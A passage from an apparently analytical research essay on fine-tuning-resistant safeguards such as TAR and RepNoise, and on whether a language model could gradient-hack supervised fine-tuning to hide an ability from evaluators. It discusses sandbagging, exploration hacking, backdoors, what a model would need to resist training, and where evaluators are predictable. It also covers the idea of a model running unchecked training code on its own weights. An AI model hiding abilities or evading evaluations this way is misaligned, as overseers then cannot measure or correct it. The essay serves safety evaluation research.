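| Model | Accuracy at start | Smallest rate | 5 times | 8 times | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected Llama | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
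| RepNoise | 33% | 510 (47%) | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| GradDiff | 23% | 510 (44%) | 223 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29% | 510 (31%) | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered model | 41% | – | – | – | 510 (48%) | 126 |

ELM and GradDiff are unlearning methods without an outer loop. GradDiff raises the loss on text about the unwanted subject and keeps it low on other text. Its average of 223 steps is unreliable because the three runs differed enormously and at least one didn't reach 60%.

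At the four larger learning rates, TAR lasted 3.8, 2.5, 2.9 and 3.3 times as long as ELM. These ratios are rough because the researchers seem to have checked accuracy only every ten steps, and ELM lasted just two to four of those intervals. But TAR lasted longer at all four rates, so the outer loop probably helped. It is less clear that an outer loop was needed, because GradDiff, which has none, did about as well as TAR at the three highest rates.

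The 60% target is higher than the unprotected model's starting score of 48%, so even a model that had lost no knowledge had to improve to reach it, perhaps partly by getting better at this kind of test. At the second-smallest learning rate, the unprotected model reached the target in 30 steps. ELM took 33, although it started at 20%. Its knowledge must have been almost entirely intact, because such a short run could hardly have taught it the answers to questions that weren't in the training data. TAR needed about 96 more steps than the unprotected model at that learning rate and between 46 and 56 more at the higher ones.

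The filtered model shows what relearning looks like when most of the relevant text was missing from the start. At ten times the smallest rate, TAR passed 60% after 66 steps, while the filtered model reached only 48% after 510. But at the highest rate, the filtered model passed 60% after 126 steps, about twice as many as TAR needed. Fast recovery alone therefore doesn't prove that knowledge was hidden. Some of the improvement may also have nothing to do with biology, since picking the longest answer already does well on these questions.

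The comparison is also uneven because the filtered model has a different base model. That base model doesn't learn effectively at the lower rates even without filtering, so the table has no results for it there.

### Why TAR held at the smallest learning rate

At the smallest learning rate, TAR's accuracy rose by only two percentage points in 510 steps, while ELM's passed 60% after 120 steps. Six other defences also lasted all 510 steps, but their accuracy climbed to between 44% and 56%.

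The run may have been too short. If a learning rate five times smaller needs five times as many steps, TAR's 126 steps at the second-smallest rate correspond to 630 at the smallest. The same calculation gives 608 and 660 for the next two rates. All three exceed the run's 510 steps. The researchers also varied the rate during each run, and accounting for this makes the shortfall larger. TAR's knowledge might therefore have returned soon after the test stopped. The nearly constant accuracy up to that point fits a loss that plateaus and then drops suddenly, as in the two-weight network.

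But the number of steps needed doesn't always scale this way. In a separate test, Rosati and colleagues trained models to give harmful answers. At the second-smallest learning rate, the original RepNoise model passed 60% harmful answers after 216 steps, which would correspond to 1,080 steps at the smallest rate. Yet after 2,597 steps at the smallest rate, it still gave harmful answers only about 10% of the time, so too little training is an unlikely explanation. The model may have settled in a shallow dip in the loss surface that larger steps would cross, or some updates may have been so small that they disappeared when the computer rounded the weights. The effect may also have nothing to do with RepNoise, because the original RepNoise model was based on Llama 2 and the paper gives no results for an unprotected Llama 2 model.

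Rounding can't fully explain TAR's result, because ELM and the unprotected Llama both learned at the smallest rate. The outer loop may also have fitted TAR's resistance to particular step sizes. The revised version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reports that TAR's robustness varied at some learning rates that the outer loop hadn't simulated. A much longer run at the smallest rate would help to explain the result, because if the knowledge returned after about 700 steps, the smaller steps would only have delayed it.

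Vanishing gradients seem an unlikely cause of TAR's resistance, at least at the start of fine-tuning. TAR's developers found that during the attack that produced the loss plateau, entropy stayed near its maximum for about 200 steps, meaning the model gave nearly all tokens equal probability. The slope of the loss with respect to the right token's score is then about −0.99999, almost as steep as it can be. The gradient at the output layer was therefore strong, which fits the very large early gradients that Qi and colleagues measured.

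When Rosati and colleagues investigated how the earlier defences work, they found no unusually large weights in any of them, which is evidence against the mechanism that SpecDef uses. In RepNoise, GradDiff and one other method, runs that failed to restore the knowledge reached a region where gradients were small and the loss stopped changing. The researchers suspect that the defences flatten the loss surface specifically for harmful data.

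To test this, they sharpened the curvature of the protected models without changing the models' answers. RepNoise had lasted all 510 steps before, but now failed after 26. However, the unprotected model also took fewer steps, 20 instead of 100. The change may have worked much like a higher learning rate, so it doesn't establish that the defences had created unusual flatness. The results for TAR were mixed, with average accuracy reaching 51% but at least one run breaking the model.

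Optimizers that take curvature into account also gave mixed results. One restored TAR's knowledge in 86 steps. Another worked on the unprotected model but broke the TAR model in every run. With a third, the unprotected model reached 62% at the highest learning rate, while TAR stayed near 30%. Rosati and colleagues present two of these optimizers as very effective against the earlier defences, but at least one of them was not very effective against TAR. The failures suggest that the surface around TAR's weights is hard to train on.

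### A verdict on each case

The table gives the most likely explanation for each case and says whether a decisive test exists.

| Case | Most likely explanation | Decisive test |
|---|---|---|
| Pope's network | Vanishing gradients | Done: the activations showed a dead layer |
| MLAC | Ability gone | Not found: reading gender from the blocked model's features before any fine-tuning |
| SOPHON | A long plateau, with useful features still present | Not found: measuring the gradients on the plateau |
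| RepNoise | Ability suppressed | Done: harmless data restored much of it |
| TAR | Ability suppressed, and unstable early training | Partly done: the knowledge returned, but no long run at a small learning rate found |
| SEAM | Ability suppressed, with collapse under harmful training | Done: a method without fine-tuning brought it out |
| CTRAP and SDD | Probably the same as SEAM | Not found: bringing out the ability without fine-tuning |
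| Token Buncher | Small gradients caused by low entropy | Not found: an outside test with other kinds of training |
| Filtered models | Most of the knowledge absent | Partly done: harmless text restored nothing, but no comparison with equal amounts of data found |
| Networks that lost plasticity | Partly dormant units | Done: refreshing little-used units prevented the loss |

Gradient descent could not train Pope's network to produce a sine, but resetting the dead layer would probably have made this possible, and the layer protected nothing that was hard to obtain.

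SOPHON's classifier eventually overtook a freshly initialized network in some of the longer runs, which would be unexpected if the classifier had lost everything useful. Its features were probably still there during the plateau, so this is a case of masking, though getting past it took a lot of training.

MLAC is the best candidate for a method that removed an ability, because the blocked model learned to identify gender only about as well as a randomly initialized model did. But the useful features could still have been intact, with every fine-tuning attempt failing to use them. If resetting a small part of the network made it learn the task faster than a random one, the information was still there after MLAC training.

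Rosati and colleagues tested whether noisy gradients explained the earlier defences' resistance by averaging each update over more examples. This made little difference to most of the defences, but the filtered model, which had failed to reach 60% in 510 steps at one learning rate, now reached it in about 200. The researchers suggest that filtering might have obscured the gradient for the harmful task. A simpler explanation is that each update used more examples, so the model may have seen more data in those 200 steps than in the original 510. Separating the two explanations would require comparing runs that use the same total amount of text.

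## Whether a model could place itself in such a state

Weights that resist gradient descent exist, so a network might end up with them, as Pope speculated after his experiment. But developers who controlled every part of the process could make a large language model resist reliably for only a few hundred steps, so it should be even harder for a model to resist training by itself.

### The argument from failed safeguards

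*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, posted on LessWrong on 11 March 2026, argues for the second conclusion. Charlie Griffin, who works on AI control at the UK AI Security Institute, appears to be one of its authors. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, and elicitation means bringing out an ability that a model may be hiding.

In the post's scenario, evaluators take a set of questions with known answers, fine-tune the model on some of them, and test it on the rest. If the model has been failing on purpose, training on correct answers should bring the ability out, and the final score should be close to the best the model can do. Suppose that a roughly human-level model has formed a goal during training that it can pursue only after release. It knows that evaluators will fine-tune it to look for dangerous abilities and will hold it back if they find any. It therefore has to influence its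 own weights in advance, so that the fine-tuned version still fails the test.

Hiding an ability differs from gradient hacking as Hubinger first described it, in which a network protects its objective. A model can protect its goal by doing well in training, because gradient descent changes little when the loss is low. But a model that hides an ability does badly on the task the evaluators are training it on, so the loss is high and the model has to stop the training from working.

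The argument has four premises.

1. TAR's outer loop optimizes a model's weights directly for resistance, and its developers choose the optimizer and the data.
2. Other people can still undo this resistance within several hundred steps.
3. A model can influence only its own activations and outputs, and a developer can change those too, along with the weights and the training process.
4. The model is not much more intelligent than the researchers.

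The first two premises imply that either no weights resist fine-tuning, or such weights exist and TAR can't find them. The post treats a proof that none exist as unlikely, and argues only that TAR seems unable to find them. If developers can't find them, a model, which has fewer options, should find it hard too. This claim is stronger than saying that training is unlikely to reach such weights by accident.

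The post lists several caveats. Tamper-resistance methods may improve. Developers usually apply them after pretraining, while a model with its own goals might emerge earlier, with more training left to shape its weights. *Deep Ignorance* shows, using models trained on filtered data, that changes to pretraining can have much longer-lasting effects, though according to the post, leaving out data is unlikely to create a model with its own goals. The argument also covers only supervised fine-tuning, and modern language models go through several other kinds of training.

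If developers fail to make a model resist fine-tuning, that is some evidence that a model would fail to do this to itself. But if developers succeeded, a model still might not be able to do the same. Better safeguards would therefore weaken the post's argument without showing that a model could place itself in such a state.

The third premise depends on what a model's outputs can do. If a model writes and runs training code for its developers, and nobody checks the code, it could in principle run an outer loop on a copy of its own weights, with nearly the same means as a developer. Preventing this is mainly a matter of computer security, and past tamper-resistance research doesn't help much.

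### How much searching the outer loops did

The table shows how much simulated training three of the searches used. A weight update here means one change to one weight, so one step on a network with a thousand weights counts as a thousand updates.

| Search | Weights in the network | Outer steps | Simulated training steps | Simulated weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pope's network | About 45,000 | 100,000 | 7 to 12 million | 0.3 to 0.5 trillion |
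| MLAC, with 16 simulated steps | About 4 million | 50,000 | 800,000 | About 3 trillion |
| TAR, biosecurity | 8 billion | 750 | 48,000 | About 380 trillion |

TAR's search took the fewest steps but by far the most weight updates. We can't infer how rare the resistant weights are from either count, because an outer loop doesn't search at random. Lu and colleagues' bound implies that 12 million random starts for a plain network with Pope's layer sizes would have at most about one chance in 750 billion of producing a dead network. Pope's outer loop succeeded because each cycle also calculated which way to move the weights.

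The two-weight network shows what this calculation adds. The network computes y = a·b·x. Suppose that b = 0 and that its current task is to output zero, which it already does perfectly. The loss is (ab)²/2, and its slope is zero for both weights, whatever the value of a. Later, somebody will fine-tune the network to compute y = x with a learning rate of 0.1. The first step of that run leaves a unchanged and moves b to 0.1a, so the new loss is

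(0.1a² − 1)²/2

and its slope with respect to the starting value of a is

0.2a(0.1a² − 1).

| Starting value of a | Slope for a on the current task | Loss after one step of later training | Slope of that later loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.405 | −0.18 |
| 3.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0 | 40.5 | 18 |

An outer loop that maximizes the later loss will lower *a* if it starts below 3.16, which moves the network towards the plateau at the origin. If *a* starts above 3.16, the outer loop will raise it, which moves the network towards the steep region where training diverges. Ordinary training on the current task doesn't change *a*, because the slope of its loss with respect to *a* is zero in every row. The network also outputs zero in every row, so its outputs can't be used to predict how the later run will go.

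Even with its first-order shortcut, TAR computes the gradient at the weights where a simulated attack ends, and ordinary training never reaches those weights. To make itself resistant to fine-tuning, a network in ordinary training would have to predict where fine-tuning would take it and how changing its current weights would alter the result.

The model would also need a way to make the change. When the training data is fixed, each step of gradient descent follows the slope of the current loss, and the model can't add a term of its own. The weights have the most room to move in directions that hardly affect the loss. But *Scheming AIs* points out that when many different goals would lead to the same good performance in training, a model's goal may "float around". A model that relied on this freedom to drift towards resistant weights might therefore lose the goal that gave it a reason to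 resist.

### Resisting one run or resisting everyone

A model's means may be a subset of a developer's, as the post assumes, but the two also face different tasks.

| | Developer's safeguard | Model hiding an ability |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning it has to survive | Anything an attacker tries | Only the evaluators' runs, perhaps just one |
| Knowledge of the method | Has to cover unknown methods | May be able to predict a standard method |
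| How long it has to last | As long as an attacker will pay for | Until the evaluators stop |
| The blocked ability | The developer can remove it | Has to remain for later use |
| Collapse during fine-tuning | Acceptable, and sometimes the aim | Likely to make evaluators suspicious |
| Chances to practise | Many rounds of testing and retraining | Possibly none |

TAR's results show that the number and predictability of the runs matter a great deal. Evaluators who ran only Rosati and colleagues' test at the smallest learning rate might have concluded that the model knew almost no hazardous biology, but higher rates soon brought the knowledge back. TAR's safeguard also looked much stronger when the training examples came in a familiar order, and evaluators who keep their software's default order may be more predictable than they realize.

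The few hundred steps in the post's second premise therefore measure how well TAR withstands attackers who can choose among methods. A model that only has to survive one predictable fine-tuning run faces an easier problem, and an outer loop has already come close to solving it. The failure of safeguards against determined attackers is thus weaker evidence than the post suggests, and this is the most serious weakness in its argument. However, this doesn't show that a model could solve the easier problem without an outer loop.

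Evaluators can remove much of this advantage with little effort by trying several runs and keeping the best score, as a determined attacker would. Runs on the same model won't be fully independent, so changing the learning rate, optimizer and data order would probably help more than repeating the same run. The more evaluators vary their methods, the closer the model's task comes to that of a developer trying to make a model resist fine-tuning.

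In other ways, hiding an ability is harder than building a safeguard. Leaving hazardous facts out of pretraining gave some of the longest resistance on record, but a model hiding an ability for later use has to keep the knowledge that ability depends on. A developer may not mind if an attack ruins the model, as many attacks on TAR did, but evaluators who saw a capable model break after a few steps would at least lower the learning rate and try again. Developers also fine-tune a model several times before release to make it useful. They would notice if it resisted all of this training, so it would have to resist only the fine-tuning used to test for the hidden ability.

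One failed search also doesn't show that better weights don't exist. TAR simulated fairly short attacks, and PATCHER got more resistance by simulating longer ones. The safeguards tested so far came from a few methods with modest computing budgets, so a better search might find weights that resist fine-tuning more strongly.

### What a model would need to know and control

Sharkey (2022), in *Circumventing interpretability*, lists what an AI system would need in order to hack its gradients. The paper is about systems that hide their thoughts from researchers, but its list applies equally well to hiding an ability from fine-tuning. The system would need

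- at least an approximate model of its own weights
- a model of how particular changes to the weights would change its thinking
- knowledge of which outputs would produce the errors, and so the gradients, that it wants
- a way to do all this without damaging its ability to keep doing it after the update
- enough secrecy, or enough gaps in surveillance, to plan without being caught.

An outer loop needs none of this knowledge because it has the exact weights and calculates the effect of changing them. It also works on the network from outside, so an update can't damage the loop. The fourth requirement seems especially hard to meet for a model inside the training process. Training changes the weights the model uses for planning, so a plan that takes a thousand steps has to survive a thousand updates.

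Sharkey considers gradient hacking possible, but expects that any system capable of it would have easier ways to escape oversight. He makes an exception for systems that aim to protect their goals from updates. His list applies only to deliberate hacking. Networks have lost plasticity through ordinary training, without any information about their own weights. As far as anyone has shown, that loss is general and doesn't protect a chosen ability.

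When the training data is fixed, a model has little control over how gradient descent changes the scores at its output layer. For each word it predicts, the model gives every possible token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. The slope for the correct token's score is its probability minus 1, as with SOPHON's classifiers, and the slope for any other token's score is that token's probability. If a model gives the correct token 40% and a wrong one 60%, the slopes are −0.6 and +0.6, so gradient descent raises the correct token's score and lowers the wrong one's. If the model gives almost everything to the wrong token, the slopes are close to −1 and +1, so gradient descent pushes the scores more strongly in the same directions.

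A model can choose its probabilities to change how hard the gradient pushes and which wrong answers it pushes down, but it can't make training push the correct answer down. The gradient at the output approaches zero only when the model already gives the correct answer with near certainty, and then it is no longer hiding anything. The gradient there is therefore strong whenever a model answers badly on purpose. To resist training, the model would have to weaken or disrupt the gradient on its way back through the earlier layers, as the dead layer did in Pope's network.

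The model could also let the loss fall without revealing the ability, for example by memorizing the training answers. Something loosely similar happened with Pope's network, whose error fell although it had learned nothing about the sine curve's shape. But the model does not control how the loss falls, because gradient descent follows the steepest slope. Bringing out an existing ability usually takes very little training, as it did with the biology knowledge in the ELM model.

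### Replies from the comments

One commenter on *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* gave a theoretical reason for agreeing with the post. The reason rests on a conjecture that gradient descent, with suitable settings, approximates Bayesian learning, in which later evidence can always cancel earlier evidence. A Bayesian learner multiplies its odds by the strength of each new piece of evidence. If a model gave the correct answer odds of one to a million, and each example favoured that answer ten to one, six examples would make the odds even. If the model had made the odds a thousand times worse beforehand, evening them would take only three more examples.

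The two-weight network behaves similarly near the origin, since starting much closer to it delays training only a little. But Bayesian learning can't raise a hypothesis's probability from exactly zero, and gradient descent didn't revive Pope's dead layer in any of his reruns. So at least some networks don't fit the conjecture. The commenter also admitted that this intuition is some way from a mathematical proof.

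Another commenter compared training to cooling, in which a material settles into a form it can't easily leave. They asked how anyone would use a loss function to make a network forget modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) once the network had found a general method for it. This is a fair objection to the claim that training is always reversible. But evaluators only need a model to use an ability it already has, which doesn't require reversing its training.

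Much of the discussion concerned reinforcement learning, where a model's own answers become its training data. In exploration hacking, a model avoids certain answers so that training can't reinforce them. The commenter who had made the Bayesian argument called gradient hacking in reinforcement learning well established. Another commenter asked for a source and said that their one attempt to bring out exploration hacking hadn't worked very well. The first commenter cited *towards deconfusing gradient hacking* and explained that they had meant only that gradient hacking was clearly possible, not that it was easy or that current models could do it.

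Another comment suggested that exploration hacking might push a model into a state where later reinforcement learning, or even supervised fine-tuning, fails to change its behaviour. This is the most plausible way anyone in the discussion proposed for a model to put itself in such a state, because reinforcement learning gives the model some influence over its own updates. The model would still have to know which answers would lead, after many updates, to weights that resist a different kind of training. This requirement is close to the third item on Sharkey's list.

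In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues trained language models to resist reinforcement learning and found that supervised fine-tuning quickly recovered the abilities the models were suppressing. The researchers had expected this, because they had created the resistance through narrow fine-tuning and the models reasoned openly about underperforming. They hadn't trained the models to resist supervised fine-tuning, so the result is only weak evidence against the two-stage route, but it does show that resistance to one kind of training needn't carry over to another. They also examined leading models that they hadn't trained to resist. Some of these reasoned explicitly about limiting their exploration if they had enough information about their training, though such reasoning falls far short of controlling the outcome.

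The discussion also covered backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears. Safety training often fails to remove them, and one commenter took this as a sign that a model could learn something that gradient descent can't practically remove. The commenter also noted that someone who knew the trigger could train the behaviour away. A backdoor can survive because the training examples don't contain the trigger, so the loss barely depends on the hidden behaviour. Backdoors are therefore a poor comparison for the post's scenario, in which evaluators train directly on the ability they suspect the model of hiding.

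### Testing whether a model can resist

A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause serious harm. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) considers what such an argument must establish about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. A safety case that relies on fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities has to assume that the model can't resist the fine-tuning. Balesni and colleagues wrote that gradient hacking might be far beyond the AI systems of the time, and that its requirements were understudied.

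Balesni and colleagues propose testing for simpler abilities that a gradient hacker would probably need. One is to reason through many steps without writing any of them down. Another is to tell an evaluation from real use, which an existing test measures with 400 examples, half taken from benchmarks and half from conversations with real users. The last is to evade a probe, a small program that reads a model's activations to detect what they represent. Balesni and colleagues think a model that can't do these things is very unlikely to be capable of gradient hacking.

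This reasoning no longer holds once models can do all three, and Balesni and colleagues knew of no evaluation that could rule out gradient hacking after that point. They sketch two candidate evaluations. In the first, evaluators ask the model to pick two unlikely tokens and split its probability between them 60 to 40. The model succeeds if the two tokens together receive more than 95% of the probability, in roughly that ratio. They regard this ability as a precursor to gradient hacking, which makes sense because the output probabilities determine the gradients at the output layer.

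The second candidate tests resistance directly. Evaluators tell a model how they are going to fine-tune it and on what task, and instruct it to resist. They then compare three scores:

a = the original score

b = the score after fine-tuning with the instruction to resist

c = the score after fine-tuning without the instruction

The model counts as able to resist if a ≤ b ≪ c. For example, a = 25%, b = 30% and c = 70% would be strong evidence of resistance, but the same scores with b = 68% would not.

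The test relies on the model's cooperation. If b equals c, the model may be unable to resist, or it may be able to resist but have chosen not to show it. Balesni and colleagues point this out and consider the test unsuitable in its current form. Successful resistance would be alarming, but a failure to resist would give little reassurance about the kind of model that worries them.

The test also doesn't show whether a model could have moved itself to resistant weights earlier, which is part of the scenario in the forum post. Both fine-tuning runs start from the same weights, so comparing them shows only whether the instruction makes the model process the examples in a way that slows learning. If the model had already moved to resistant weights, both runs would fail and all three scores would be low, just as they would be for a model that never had the ability. A long prompt could also slow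 learning by distracting the model. Evaluators could check for this with a third run that uses a neutral instruction of the same length.

As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to show a language model resisting supervised fine-tuning through its own reasoning, without having been trained to resist. This is weak evidence that models can't do it, since few people appear to have looked. The forum post suggests using tamper-resistance methods to build test models that resist other kinds of training. Researchers could do the same for fine-tuning by giving evaluators a model like TAR's, without telling them about its hidden ability, and checking whether they find it.

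### Why evaluators want to rule it out

Griffin explained in the comments that the question matters, even though evaluators can't always use supervised fine-tuning, because some important tests do have known correct answers. His example was a safety case for untrusted monitoring, in which developers use a model they don't fully trust to check the work of another model, which may be a copy of it. If the monitor can recognize its own writing, it might let a copy's misbehaviour pass. The safety case uses fine-tuning to estimate how well a model could recognize its own text, and Griffin said it had a "missing piece" where it needed to rule out gradient hacking.

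A model that couldn't hack its gradients might still do better in practice than it does after fine-tuning. Balesni and colleagues give the example of physics problems that a model could solve either with exact mathematics or by running a simulation. If the training examples show only exact mathematics, a model that is better at simulation may become less likely to use it, and its score will understate what it can do. In tasks with many steps, the model's own earlier steps may also look different from the training examples, and a capable model might notice the difference and start underperforming again.

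Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats gradient hacking as a smaller concern than ordinary failures of fine-tuning. A model might do best with strategies that no human would use, so training it to imitate human solutions could hold it back. Fine-tuning might also need more examples than the evaluators have. And in architectures that pass information through the same layers many times, gradient descent might not converge at all, so such a model could resist fine-tuning even if neither it nor anyone else intended that.
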